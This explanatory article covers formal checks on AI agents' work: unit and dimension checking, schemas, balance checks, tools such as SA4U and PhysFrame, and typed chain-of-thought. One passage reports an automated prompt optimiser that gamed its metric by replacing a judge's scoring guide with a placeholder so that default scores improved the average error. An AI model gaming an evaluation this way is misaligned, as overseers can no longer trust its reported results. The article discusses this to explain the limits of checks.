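# Types, Units and Other Simple Formal Checks on the Work of AI Agents

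## What types, units, schemas and conservation laws are, and why they are used as checks

Formal checks are small programs that test an AI agent's work against rules that every correct result must obey. An agent here is a language model that works in steps and uses tools such as a code runner, a file system or a web service. The rules come from older fields: types from programming languages, units and conservation laws from engineering and physics, and schemas, which describe the form a record must have, from data processing. In a well-known case from 1999, without such a check, NASA lost a spacecraft to a mismatch of units.

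### The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter

NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter, a weather satellite for Mars, on September 23, 1999, as it entered orbit. During the flight, the spacecraft had periodically fired small thrusters to remove momentum that built up in the flywheels controlling its orientation. Each firing also pushed it slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the size of each push and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The file's specification required newton-seconds, the metric unit of impulse (force multiplied by time). NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) found that the program wrote pound-seconds instead. A pound of force is about 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software, which read the figures as newton-seconds, underestimated every push by that factor.

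The errors were small, but they added up over nine months. The firings also came 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators had expected, because sunlight on the spacecraft's lopsided solar array kept twisting it. The navigators had aimed for the spacecraft to pass 226 kilometres above the surface on its first approach. The investigators estimated that it came in at 57 kilometres, and it could not survive below 80.

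People had several chances to catch this. For the first four months of the flight, formatting errors and wrongly specified orientation data made the file unusable. Engineers fixed those problems, and within a week of the repaired file coming into use in April 1999, it was apparent that its figures understated the effect of the firings. But Doppler tracking measures speed only along the line between the spacecraft and Earth, and most of the thrust acted at right angles to that line. The team pursued the discrepancy by e-mail instead of using the formal procedure for reporting anomalies. The spacecraft was also computing the same pushes on board, in the correct unit, and sending velocity data to Earth, but the navigators learned this only long after launch. According to NASA's case study *Lost In Translation* (2009), investigators found no evidence of complete end-to-end testing of the ground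 program. The tests that engineers did run, on the module and on the navigation system, missed the error (NASA, 2000). Engineers identified the wrong unit six days after the loss.

The formatting errors got attention because they stopped the work, but the wrong unit produced plausible numbers in a file that loaded normally. Such silent errors, which give a wrong result without any error message, are also common when agents do the work. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested an agent built on gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in simulated airline customer service. In 78 per cent of the agent's failures, the booking database ended up wrong even though no tool had returned an error. For instance, the cancellation tool would cancel any existing booking, whether or not the airline's policy allowed it.

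### Four kinds of invariant

An invariant is a property that every correct result must have, so a violation proves an error. A formal check tests an invariant mechanically and gives the same verdict every time, as a program that compared the unit in the file with the unit in the specification would have done. In open-ended review, a person or a second model looks for anything wrong with the work without a fixed list of rules, as the navigators did when they puzzled over their tracking data.

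A type is a label on a value or expression that determines which operations may apply to it. In a spreadsheet, for example, a price can be added to another number but not to the word "unknown". A type checker is a program that tests, usually before code runs, whether every operation fits the types of its inputs.

A dimension is a kind of physical quantity, such as length or time, and a unit is a particular scale for measuring it, such as metres or centimetres. If a carpenter adds 2 metres to 30 centimetres and writes down 32, the dimensions match because both are lengths, but the answer is wrong because the units differ. *SA4U* (Taylor, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes the same mistake in ArduPilot, an open-source control program for drones. One line subtracted metres from centimetres when estimating the distance to an obstacle, so the drone could fail to detect that it would pass too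 close. Earlier checkers that tracked only dimensions accepted the line. They would also have accepted the Mars file, because pound-seconds and newton-seconds both measure impulse. Research cited in *SA4U* attributes over 10 per cent of bugs in drone firmware to this family of errors, and over 30 per cent of those errors cause crashes.

A schema is a machine-readable description of the fields, types and allowed values of a piece of data. An online booking form applies a schema when it rejects 13 as the month or an empty surname.

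Under a conservation law, some quantity, such as the mass in a sealed vessel, is neither created nor destroyed. The corresponding formal check is a balance check, which tests whether the starting amount, plus what came in, minus what went out, equals what remains. A monthly bank statement must pass this check. A simpler check of the same kind applies to invoices. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes an oversight system for business software, includes a test that the line items add up to the stated total.

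Many of these checks need annotations, which are types, units or other labels that the check can read. A person or tool must first add them to the data, because a bare number in a file, such as 4.45, could be in pounds or newtons.

### What a pass proves

An invariant is a necessary condition of correctness, so a result that violates it is wrong. The condition is not sufficient, so a wrong result can also satisfy it. For example, an invoice may add up even if a clerk invented every item on it. Similarly, an agent that forgets the ½ in the formula for kinetic energy, ½mv², gets an answer that is correctly in joules but twice as large as it should be.

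*Safety and Soundness*, a Brown University textbook chapter on programming languages, likewise explains that a language that prevents operations on the wrong kinds of value ensures that computations are meaningful, but not that they are correct. For example, the expression 5 + (2 × 3) has the type Number, and a sound type checker guarantees that running it yields a number. That guarantee would hold whether the result was 11, the right answer, or 21, which comes from adding before multiplying.

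The more wrong results a check catches, the stronger the evidence a pass gives that a result is correct. Suppose that 80 of an agent's 100 results are correct, and that a check flags 30 per cent of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. Then 80 correct and 14 wrong results pass, and the chance that a passed result is correct rises from 80 per cent to 80/94, or about 85 per cent. A check that flagged 90 per cent of the wrong ones would raise it to about 98 per cent. In general, if p is the share of results that are correct and r is the share of wrong ones that the check flags, the chance is p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r)). If the rule really is an invariant, a result that fails the check is wrong, whatever the values of p and r.

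### Soundness, completeness and timing

A checker can make two kinds of error. Meyer, in *Soundness and completeness*, gives the example of a bank, which may let a fraudulent payment through or may reject the card of a genuine customer who is travelling. The second error is a false alarm, meaning a flag on something that was in order. Recall is the share of real errors that a check or reviewer flags, and precision is the share of flags that point to real errors. The University of Washington's course slides, *Static & dynamic analysis*, call a checker sound if it misses no errors, which means 100 per cent recall, and complete if it raises no false alarms, which means 100 per cent precision.

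"Sound" and "complete" are both relative to the property under test. A sound type checker misses no type errors, but it will miss most of the mistakes in a program if most of them are of other kinds. Usage also varies. According to an abstract from the programming conference SPLASH (2016), people who analyse running programs typically call a tool sound when it warns only of true bugs, which is what the Washington slides call complete.

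For most interesting questions about how a program will behave, no checker can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish. Henry Rice proved a general theorem to this effect in 1953. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will divide by zero. If we add a division by zero as the last step of a program that contains no other division, the new program divides by zero exactly when the original finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing had already shown no program can do in every case.

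Designers therefore choose whether a tool will reject some correct programs or miss some errors. Sound type checkers reject some programs that would have run correctly. Bug-finding tools for whole programs tend to miss errors instead. *In Defense of Soundiness*, a manifesto in the magazine *Communications of the ACM*, says that every realistic whole-program tool its signatories know of is deliberately unsound in some way, because treating every language feature cautiously would produce too many false alarms or take too long. It also describes the type system of TypeScript, a popular language for web software, as unsound but very useful. Programmers can create further gaps with an escape hatch, a language feature that turns off type checking for a value or line.

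The timing of a check also matters. A static check reads the program text before anything runs, and its result can cover every input the program might later receive. A dynamic check examines the actual data during a run. It can settle questions that a type checker usually leaves open, such as whether a list has a tenth item, but only for that run. Other checks wait for the finished output. Adding up the lines of an invoice is one example, and Rice's theorem doesn't prevent it because all the numbers are there. When an agent changes things in the world, however, a check at the end may come too late. Reddy and colleagues placed their checks just before each change to the booking database.

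### The case for cheap checks

Formal checks take little computation to run. The checks that Reddy and colleagues use look up a booking and compare the proposed change with a rule written in code, without another call to a language model. Setting up formal checks takes more work, because somebody has to write the rules and supply the annotations. Taylor and colleagues name that burden as a dominant reason why programmers have not adopted unit checkers. When they wrote, no popular open-source drone firmware used the existing libraries for labelling units.

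A formal check always gives the same verdict on the same input. A language model acting as judge may score identical outputs differently from one run to the next, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes, because it samples its words at random. Repeatability makes a check easier to audit, and the audit is worth doing because a check can give the same wrong verdict every time. Reddy and colleagues compared their checks' refusals with the correct course of action for each task. The check on cancellations had blocked 161 actions, all of them rightly. The check on baggage had blocked 42, but the agent should have taken 40 of those actions, so the rule being checked was not an invariant.

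Fluent text does not affect the result of a formal check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026), a field report on systems that use model judges, describes a judge that gave four points out of five to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error. The judge counted the error handling as a strength, describing it as defensive. In the airline tests, one simulated customer told a false story to get a cancellation that policy forbade. The agent handled the case correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the checks in place, and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The checks worked because the rule depended on the database record, not on the customer's story.

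A check that cannot be persuaded can still be exploited. In one of Wahi's early prototypes, a program that was supposed to improve a judge's instructions replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing ratings, the surrounding code filled in a 3 for each missing rating, and the average error against the reference scores fell from 0.96 to 0.92. A mechanical selection rule, working exactly as written, then promoted the placeholder as the best version.

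A check can also cover every output, whereas people have to sample. One navigator and a team lead handled the orbiter's navigation, in an operations project running three missions at once. A program could have compared the units in every file. In the airline experiment, applying a set of four checks to every relevant change the agent proposed raised the rate of successful runs from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent. The chance of succeeding on the same task five times out of five rose from 8 to 26 per cent. Nearly all of the gain came from the check on cancellations. With gpt-5.2, a much stronger model, the success rate rose from 61.2 to 71.6 per cent, but Reddy and colleagues did not repeat that experiment.

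These points favour running formal checks first and on everything, and keeping open-ended review for what they cannot settle. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in agent logs, similarly assigns schema checks to a program and questions of tone and harmfulness to a judge. Wahi adds that a mechanical rejection should override a model's approval, and never the reverse. That rule is right for true invariants, because a violation proves an error even if a reviewer approves the output, but it would be a bad rule for the baggage check.

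### Errors that nobody thought to rule out

The main objection to formal checks is that they find only violations of rules that somebody thought to state. NASA's next Mars mission is an example. After losing the orbiter, NASA corrected the navigation software for the Mars Polar Lander, which was already on its way. The lander reached Mars on the right course in December 1999 but crashed. Very probably, according to University of Washington's *Two NASA failures*, its spring-loaded legs bounced when they unfolded during the descent, and the control software registered the jolt as a landing and shut off the engine. A check of units or types would have missed this, because the touchdown signal had the right form but came at the wrong time. A formal check could have caught the fault only if someone had written down that a touchdown signal cannot be genuine while the lander is high above the ground.

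The objection is sound, but it applies less to general rules than to specific ones. Someone can require that units match the specification without foreseeing that a particular program will write pound-seconds. The orbiter project had stated this rule but had nothing to enforce it.

Open-ended review doesn't reliably find what the rules leave out either. The navigators noticed the orbiter's anomaly in April and had not explained it by September. One of Wahi's model judges gave four out of five for robustness to a service that would run out of memory under sustained load, while a human expert gave it one. Still, an engineer reading through the lander's descent sequence might have asked how the legs would affect the sensors. How often reviewers catch what checks miss would have to be measured.

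## Checking the units in a calculation

A fairly simple program could have enforced the orbiter project's rule on units. It needs a unit label on each number that goes into a calculation and a rule for what each arithmetic operation does to the labels. Engineers do the same check by hand when they notice that a formula for a distance gives an answer in seconds.

### The algebra of dimensions

Scientists treat a few dimensions as basic and define the rest in terms of them. The International System of Units (SI) has seven base dimensions, including length, mass, time and temperature. Speed is length divided by time, and acceleration is length divided by time squared. A checker can store any dimension as a list of exponents, one for each base dimension. If a problem involves only length and time, speed is (1, −1), acceleration is (1, −2), and a pure number is (0, 0).

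Kennedy (1996), in *Programming languages and dimensions*, built dimensions into the type system of a programming language. The rules for arithmetic are:

- Multiplication adds the two lists of exponents, and division subtracts one from the other.
- A power multiplies every entry, so squaring doubles the entries and a square root halves them.
- Addition, subtraction and comparison require equal lists.
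- Exponentials, logarithms and trigonometric functions require a list of zeros and return a pure number.

The exponent in exp(x) must be a pure number because only quantities with the same dimension can be added. The series for exp(x) begins 1 + x + x²/2, so if x were a length, the series would add a number, a length and an area. Constants typed into a program, such as the 2 in 2a, count as pure numbers. Kennedy makes an exception for zero, which can take any dimension, because otherwise a program could not compare a speed with zero to test whether it is negative.

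A car that travels at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration a stops after a distance of v²/(2a). If v is 20 m/s and a is 5 m/s², the distance is 400/10, or 40 metres. The checker represents the units of each quantity as a pair of exponents, the first for length and the second for time. Speed is (1, −1), so v² is (2, −2). Deceleration is (1, −2), and 2a has the same pair because 2 is a pure number. To divide v² by 2a, the checker subtracts the second pair from the first and gets (1, 0), which is a length.

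Now suppose an agent gets this calculation wrong in one of four ways:

| What the agent does | Result | Check of dimensions | Check of units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes v/(2a) | 2 s | fails | fails |
| Drops the 2 and writes v²/a | 80 m | passes | passes |
| Uses 9.8 m/s², the acceleration of gravity, for a | 20.4 m | passes | passes |
| Enters v as 72 km/h without converting it | 518.4 | passes | fails |

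The formula v/(2a) breaks none of the rules by itself, because a speed divided by an acceleration is a time. A checker will reject it only if someone has declared that the answer must be a length, or if a later line adds the answer to a length. The checker therefore needs a unit label on the output as well as on the inputs.

The wrong deceleration passes because 9.8 m/s² has the units of acceleration. If the agent typed 9.8 without units, the check would fail, because the checker would treat it as a pure number and the result would have the dimension of speed squared.

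The formula without the 2 passes for a more basic reason. Suppose a formula has the form vˣaʸ, possibly multiplied by a number. Its list of exponents is (x + y, −x − 2y), which equals (1, 0) only if x is 2 and y is −1. So any such formula that passes must be v²/a times a number, and the check can't determine the number. Physicists use the same reasoning, called dimensional analysis, to guess laws they have not yet derived. Kennedy gives the example of a pendulum. If its period depends only on its length l, its mass, the acceleration of gravity g and the starting angle θ, the period must be √(l/g) multiplied by some function of θ, so it doesn't depend on the mass. But an angle is a pure number, so every function of θ passes, and the check can't determine which one is correct.

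### Tracking units as well as dimensions

Kennedy reprints a 1985 engineering newsletter's account of a famous error similar to the 72 km/h one. In June of that year, the crew of the space shuttle Discovery had to point a mirror at a laser on a Hawaiian mountain, 10,023 feet above sea level. The guidance system read the number as nautical miles, so the shuttle flew upside down, with its mirror pointing at a spot 10,023 nautical miles up. A check of dimensions alone would not have caught the error, because feet and nautical miles are both units of length.

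A checker can catch such errors by storing the scale of each unit alongside its exponents. SA4U, the drone-firmware tool that Taylor and colleagues built, stores the scale as a logarithm to base 10. A metre has scale 0, a centimetre −2 and a kilometre 3. When two quantities multiply, their scales add, just as their exponents do. In the line of ArduPilot code that subtracted metres from centimetres, one side had scale 0 and the other −2, so SA4U reported an error. Using logarithms also keeps the checker's equations linear. If it stored the factors themselves, it would have to solve equations in which unknowns multiply one another, and no procedure can do that for whole numbers in every case.

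The same method works on the stopping distance. An hour is 3,600 seconds, which has scale 3.556, so a kilometre per hour has scale 3 − 3.556 = −0.556. Squaring the speed doubles this to about −1.113. The deceleration has scale 0, so the result has scale −1.113, but a result in metres should have scale 0. The difference also gives the correction factor, 10 to the power −1.113, or about 0.077. Multiplying 518.4 by this factor gives 40 metres.

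All this depends on the number 72 being labelled km/h. If the agent labels it metres per second instead, the calculation passes every check described so far.

### Errors in the conversions themselves

A program that tracks units also has to convert between them, and the conversion factors can be wrong. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) cites a weather model in which an equation converted grams to micrograms by multiplying by 10⁻⁶ instead of 10⁶, making the converted value a trillion times too small.

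F#, a Microsoft programming language with built-in units, catches only some unit errors. According to Microsoft's *Units of Measure (F#)*, the compiler converts equivalent unit formulas to one standard form, so it treats "kg m s^-2" and "m /s s * kg" as the same unit. But programmers define the conversion constants themselves. The compiler can check that a constant is labelled feet per metre, but as Allen notes, it can't check that the constant's value is 3.28084.

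Allen's calculus is a very small programming language designed for proving theorems about units. Addition requires equal units, so adding metres to feet is an error even though both are lengths. The programmer has to write the conversion, as in "x in ft", and the factor comes from a table of declarations. Exponentials and logarithms accept only plain numbers, so the programmer must convert a ratio of metres to feet to a plain number before taking its logarithm, even though the ratio is dimensionless.

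A separate program checks the table of declarations. Suppose the table lists a yard as 3 feet, a foot as 0.3048 metres and, through a typing error, a yard as 0.9 metres. Converting yards to metres through feet gives a factor of 3 × 0.3048 = 0.9144. Dividing that by the direct factor, 0.9, gives 1.016 instead of exactly 1, so the program rejects the table. It also rejects a table that declares both the metre and the foot as lengths but gives no factor between them. It can't detect a wrong factor unless another entry contradicts it, so it is worth declaring some conversions by two routes.

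Allen's calculus can also show how much a wrong conversion factor would matter. Analysis of a program can prove that no error in the factors affects the answer, identify the combination of factors on which the answer depends, or be inconclusive. For a conversion from metres to feet and back, it proves that an error has no effect, because the two factors cancel. If a program converts a speed from km/h to m/s and then computes a stopping distance, the distance depends on the square of the conversion factor, so a 1 per cent error in the factor would change the distance by about 2 per cent. The analysis is inconclusive for a sum of two lengths if only one of them has been converted, because an error would then affect only part of the total.

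Allen proved these results in Lean, a system that checks proofs by computer. The main practical drawback is that programmers must label everything. It is an open question whether a compiler could infer missing labels in a language with conversions of this kind.

### Inferring missing labels

Kennedy's *Dimension Types* describes an algorithm, known since the 1990s, that works out missing dimensions automatically when a program has no unit conversions. It gives every unlabelled quantity an unknown list of exponents and turns each operation into an equation. An addition, for instance, requires the two quantities to have the same list. The algorithm then solves the equations over the integers. According to Haynes (2026), in *Dimensional Type Systems and Deterministic Memory Management*, there may be one solution, a whole family of solutions or none, in which case the program contains an error.

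A fuller formula for the stopping distance, vt + v²/(2a), includes the distance the car covers during the driver's reaction time, t. Suppose a programmer labels v as a speed and t as a time but leaves a unlabelled, with unknown exponents (p, q) for length and time. The term vt has exponents (1, 0), and v²/(2a) has (2 − p, −2 − q). Because the formula adds the two terms, their exponents must be equal. The compiler can therefore work out that p is 1 and q is −2, which makes a an acceleration.

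Inference can also hide a mistake for a while. If the agent writes vt + v/(2a), the equations still have a solution, p = 0 and q = −1. The compiler then infers that a is the inverse of a time and reports no error until another part of the program supplies a value in m/s². The error message may therefore point to a line far from the mistake.

If the equations have many solutions, the function works for quantities of many dimensions. A squaring function, for example, accepts any dimension d and returns d². Kennedy also gives an artificial example, x² + y⁵ + z⁶. The three terms must have the same dimension, so twice the exponent in x's dimension must equal five times the exponent in y's and six times the exponent in z's. The smallest positive whole-number solution is 15, 6 and 5, so the algorithm infers the dimensions d¹⁵, d⁶ and d⁵ for x, y and z. Kennedy allows only whole-number exponents,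 on the view that a quantity such as the square root of a mass makes no physical sense. Allen allows fractions, partly because the amplitude of a wavefunction in quantum mechanics can have the unit m^(−1/2).

A reader can also use the inferred dimensions to find mistakes. For a list of quantities with dimension d, Kennedy's system infers that functions for the mean and standard deviation return a quantity with dimension d, and that a function for the variance returns one with dimension d². If an agent writes a function named "standard deviation" and the compiler infers d², the agent has probably forgotten the square root.

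Kennedy's work also suggests a way to test programs in languages that have no unit types. Kennedy (1997) proved in *Relational Parametricity and Units of Measure* that a program that passes the type checker behaves the same way when the units change. If a program violates this property, something is wrong with its dimensions. The stopping-distance program can be tested by running it once in metres and once in centimetres. The inputs 20 and 5 become 2,000 and 500, and the answer should go from 40 to 4,000. The faulty formula v/(2a) gives 2 both times, so it fails. A program with a bare 9.8 in its formula also fails. The test requires labels only on the inputs and the output, but it covers only the inputs that someone tries. A nonsensical formula can also pass by accident. Kennedy's example, (v − v)(v + t) = 0, adds a speed to a time but is true in any units.

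### Finding labels in existing programs

Even with inference, a program needs some labels to start from. Adding them to a new calculation takes little work, since the stopping-distance program needs labels only for v, a and the result. Adding them to a large existing program can take a lot of work, so robot software researchers have looked for labels that already exist in other forms.

The tool Phriky relies on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for robot software. Phriky's developers labelled the functions in the shared ROS library with units once, and the tool carries those labels through any program that calls them, so programmers don't have to annotate their own code. Allen cites a 2017 study in which a detector that needed no such annotations found inconsistent units in 11 per cent of 213 open-source robotics systems. But Phriky helps little with programs that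 don't use ROS. A later tool, Phys, also uses variable names as hints, assuming for example that a variable whose name ends in "position" is in metres. Taylor and colleagues found that names in drone firmware often mislead, because a variable called "altitude" may be in metres in one place and centimetres in another.

SA4U gets its labels from two other sources. The first is the files that define the messages between a drone and its ground station, which state the unit of each field. A programmer could easily confuse these units. In MAVLink, a common message format, more than 450 fields give distances in metres, but 35 give them in centimetres. The second source is a flight simulator, in which SA4U runs the firmware, records the values of its variables, and compares them with physical quantities whose units are known. If a variable always stays close to the drone's altitude in metres, SA4U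 labels it as metres. If it stays at a fixed multiple of the altitude, SA4U scales the unit to match. If the altitude eventually reaches the variable's value, the variable is probably a target altitude, so SA4U gives it the same unit as the altitude.

Taylor and colleagues tested SA4U in 2022 on ArduPilot and PX4, the two most popular open-source firmware projects for drones. SA4U found 14 previously unreported bugs, none of which Phys found. It also found 5 of 6 known bugs, missing one because it misclassified a multiplication as a conversion between coordinate systems. Checking the 848,562 lines of ArduPilot took about 37 minutes.

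The team checked SA4U's reports for five randomly chosen files to estimate its rate of false alarms. In this small sample, 20 of 32 reports were correct, including some duplicates, so about 38 per cent were false alarms. The rule that SA4U enforces is a true invariant, but some of the unit labels are guesses. If SA4U labels a variable as centimetres when it is in metres, it reports an error in correct code. Some false alarms also come from conversion functions that SA4U doesn't recognise. A violation proves an error only if the labels are right, so someone should confirm any report based on inferred labels before an agent changes the code.

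Taylor and colleagues also noticed that most of the new bugs crossed the boundary between functions. They suggest that manual testing exposes mistakes inside a single function, but that programmers easily misunderstand what another function expects. An agent that edits one function without reading the code that calls it runs the same risk.

### Frames of reference

Of the 14 new bugs, 12 or 13 involved a frame of reference (the text and the table in Taylor and colleagues' paper disagree). A frame of reference is the coordinate system in which a measurement is made. If an obstacle is 2 metres in front of a robot's camera, and the camera sits half a metre ahead of the robot's centre, the obstacle is 2.5 metres from the centre. Both figures are correct, but a program that uses one in place of the other makes a serious mistake. A check of dimensions and units can't detect it because both figures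 are in metres.

One of the bugs was in ArduPilot's code for avoiding obstacles. A separate system on the drone sends the angle and distance of nearby obstacles, along with a field for the coordinate frame. ArduPilot ignored this field and treated every angle as relative to the drone's own body, so the drone could fail to detect that it was on course for a collision. The fix was a test that discards any message in another frame.

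The remedy is to make the frame part of the type. In SA4U, a type consists of a unit and a frame, and values can be combined only if both are compatible. *PhysFrame* (Kate, Chinn and colleagues, 2021) checks frames in ROS programs, where even a simple commercial robot can have up to 81 of them. It infers frames from the names and values that ROS projects use by convention. For example, the axes of a robot's body normally point forward, left and up, whereas those of a camera image point right, down and forward. In one project, the code turned the axes from the first arrangement to the second for a mapping program but did not turn the results back, and PhysFrame caught the omission. Across 180 projects, it reported 190 inconsistencies, of which 154 (81 per cent) were real.

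| Tool | Where its labels come from | What it compares | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phriky | Labelled functions in the ROS library | Dimensions | Little help outside ROS |
| Phys | Labelled functions and variable names | Dimensions | Names can mislead |
| PhysFrame | ROS conventions and configuration files | Frames of reference | Works only with ROS |
| SA4U | Message definitions and simulated flights | Units and frames of reference | Inferred labels can be wrong |

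### Quantities that share a dimension

Frames are one case of a wider problem: quantities with the same dimension can mean different things. Torque (the turning effect of a force) and energy are both a force multiplied by a distance, so both have dimension mass × length² / time², but adding them makes no sense. One solution, which Kennedy mentions in passing, is to use a different base dimension for length along each axis. Work is a force along x multiplied by a distance along x, so it contains the square of x-length. Torque is a force along y multiplied by a lever along x, so it contains x-length times y-length, and the checker would reject their sum. Finer labels like these catch more errors but require more exceptions. For example, the checker would also reject Pythagoras's theorem, which adds the square of an x-length to the square of a y-length.

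Angles pose a similar problem. An angle in radians is the length of an arc divided by its radius, so it is a pure number. A check of dimensions can't distinguish 90 degrees from 90 radians, so it would miss the error in a program that takes the sine of 90, meaning degrees, and gets 0.894 instead of 1. Revolutions per second and radians per second also both have dimension 1/time, though they differ by a factor of 2π. A checker that tracks scales can treat a degree as π/180 of a radian. Allen's calculus could only approximate that factor, because its declarations accept only ratios of whole numbers. Alternatively, angle could have its own base dimension. Torque would then be energy per unit of angle, which would distinguish it from energy, but the formula for an arc's length, radius times angle, would no longer pass the check.

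Unit checking assumes that converting a unit means multiplying by a factor, which fails for temperature scales. A rise of 20 degrees Celsius equals a rise of 20 kelvins, so the factor is 1, but a reading of 20 °C is 293.15 kelvins. If an agent puts 20 into the gas law, which requires kelvins, the pressure comes out at about a fifteenth of the correct value. A good solution is to have two types, one for readings and one for differences. Subtracting one reading from another gives a difference, and adding a difference to a reading gives a reading, but adding two readings is an error. Dates work the same way, because subtracting one from another gives a duration but adding them is meaningless. Decibels are harder because they are logarithms, so adding them corresponds to multiplying the quantities they stand for. Allen leaves temperature scales, timestamps and decibels to future work.

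Ordinary dimensional analysis treats counts as pure numbers, so a checker would let a program add doctors to patients. This is easy to fix, because base dimensions don't have to be physical. Kennedy suggests money as a dimension for commercial databases, with salaries in money per unit of time. In a medical calculation, someone could declare deaths, cases and people as separate dimensions. A disease's fatality rate is then in deaths per case. If an agent divides deaths by the whole population instead, the result is in deaths per person, and the check fails.

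### How often language models make unit errors

How much a unit check helps depends on how many of an agent's errors involve units, which varies greatly with the task. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a benchmark of problems in condensed-matter physics, sorted models' errors into eight categories. Unit and dimensional errors made up less than 2 per cent, though the true share may be a little higher because a separate category for inconsistent notation included some misuse of units. Most errors came from using the wrong physical concept or from faulty mathematics or logic.

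Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues (2025) got a very different result in *Text2Model*. They asked models to turn written descriptions of chemical reactors into Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems, and counted the errors by hand. The descriptions mixed SI and other units at random, partly to test whether the models could convert them. On 26 reactor descriptions, OpenAI's GPT-4o made 50 errors in converting values to SI units. In another 63 places, its equations combined incompatible units, such as joules and calories. These two kinds of error made up about 60 per cent of its 189 errors. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so the count is mainly of historical interest, but it shows what can happen when a task requires many conversions.

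This difference affects how much a pass should raise confidence in a result. Suppose again that 80 of an agent's 100 results are correct. If a unit check catches 2 per cent of the wrong ones, a result that passes has an 80.3 per cent chance of being correct, barely higher than before the check. If it catches 60 per cent, the chance is about 91 per cent. These figures are rough because both studies counted errors, not wrong results, and one wrong result can contain several errors.

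Studies from 2026 show that newer models still make many mistakes in scientific code, but they don't measure how many involve units. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, tested input files that models wrote for MOOSE, an open-source simulation program. For three models, between 41 and 60 per cent of the files that ran described a different problem from the one requested. The figure was 68 per cent for GPT-6 Sol and 30 per cent for GPT-6.1 Terra, two newer OpenAI models. Of the first three models' 180 faulty files, 104 had a wrong coefficient. Some of these may be unit errors, but others may be like the missing 2 in the stopping distance, which no unit check would catch. The study also compared files literally, so it would have counted a correct file in a different system of units as faulty.

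*Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) tested eight models on scripts for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. On the hardest of three tasks, simulating a projectile hitting a piece of niobium, only 1 of 80 scripts was fully correct. Such a script could also contain a unit error. Suppose the projectile should travel at 2,000 metres per second, but the script gives velocities in ångströms per picosecond. The correct entry is 20, and a model that enters 2000 makes the projectile 100 times too fast.

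A unit checker can't catch an error like this from the script alone, because the script contains only the bare number. The unit has to be recorded earlier. If the agent stored the velocity as 2,000 m/s, a program could convert it while writing the script. Agents may also fail to use the unit labels a language provides. Modelica has built-in types such as Concentration and Density, which Dymola, a program that runs Modelica models, uses to check units. Rupprecht and colleagues found that GPT-4o mostly declared its variables as plain real numbers instead, so Dymola could not use those types to check their units. A unit check should therefore also reject any input or output that has no unit.

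## Checking the steps of written reasoning

Agents often do part of a calculation in prose. An agent might write that 6 clusters of 20 berries hold 120 berries, then use the 120 in its next sentence. A unit checker for program code can't check these sentences because they contain no variables or declared units. A program must turn each sentence into a typed step, with labelled inputs and a labelled output, before the check can run.

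It can then run two tests. The first checks whether each step is allowed, for example whether both inputs to an addition have the same unit. The second checks whether an unbroken path leads from the facts in the question to the answer. If an agent correctly works out that the clusters hold 120 berries and then gives a total of 187 without adding anything, its one written step passes the first test, but the solution fails the second.

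### Proofs as programs

The idea of giving types to an argument comes from the Curry–Howard correspondence, which treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a program that produces a value of that type.

A proof of "if the train is late, Ann misses her connection" is a function that takes evidence that the train is late and returns evidence that Ann misses her connection. Evidence for "A and B" is a pair containing evidence for A and evidence for B. Evidence for "A or B" is evidence for one of them, with a tag that identifies which. A proof that every number has some property is a function that takes any number and returns evidence that the number has the property.

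Arguments can then be combined in the same way as functions. Suppose a second function turns evidence that Ann misses her connection into evidence that she is late for work. Feeding the output of the first function into the second proves that if the train is late, Ann is late for work. If the second function instead requires evidence that Ann missed the last connection of the day, the types don't match and the type checker rejects the combination. The mismatch shows where the argument has a gap.

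In proof assistants such as Lean and Coq, a user enters a theorem as a type and a proof as a program, and the assistant checks that the program has that type. Passing this check therefore means much more than passing a type check in an ordinary programming language. A program whose type is "there are infinitely many primes" proves that statement, whereas knowing that 11 has the type Number tells you almost nothing about whether it is the right answer to a sum.

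### Typing the steps of a word problem

*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) applies a much simpler version of this idea to school arithmetic. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Perrier's system has only a few types of step. Extract-Number takes text and returns a number. Compute-Add and Compute-Mul take two numbers and return one. Therefore takes a number and returns the final answer. Each number also has a unit, such as "count" or US dollars. Two numbers can be added only if they have the same unit, multiplying by dollars gives dollars, and dividing by dollars is an error.

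OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote each solution as a small structured program with premises, operations and an answer. The checker then built a graph that connected each operation to its inputs and its output, and left out any operation that failed its type check. One of Perrier's examples is a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit each and 67 more fruit scattered across it. The typed solution is:

- Premises: 6 (count), 20 (count), 67 (count)
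- 6 × 20 = 120 (count)
- 120 + 67 = 187 (count)
- Therefore: 187 (count)

Both operations have valid inputs and units, and a path leads from the premises to 187, so the solution passes every test.

Perrier used two acceptance gates. The relaxed gate requires a path to the answer and valid inputs for at least 30 per cent of the steps. The strict gate raises that share to 80 per cent. It also requires consistent numbers, and valid units in at least 80 per cent of the arithmetic operations. GPT-5 attempted each question three times, and the system returned the most common answer among the accepted runs. If the gate accepted no runs, the system gave no answer.

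The unit rules catch fewer errors than one might expect. A count times a count is a count, so the checker can't distinguish clusters from fruit. A solution that wrongly added 6, 20 and 67 to get 93 would also pass. Separate labels for clusters and fruit would fix this, as they do for deaths and cases. The ban on dividing by dollars, however, rejects valid steps. To find how many $3 pens $12 will buy, an agent must divide dollars by dollars, which the ordinary algebra of units allows.

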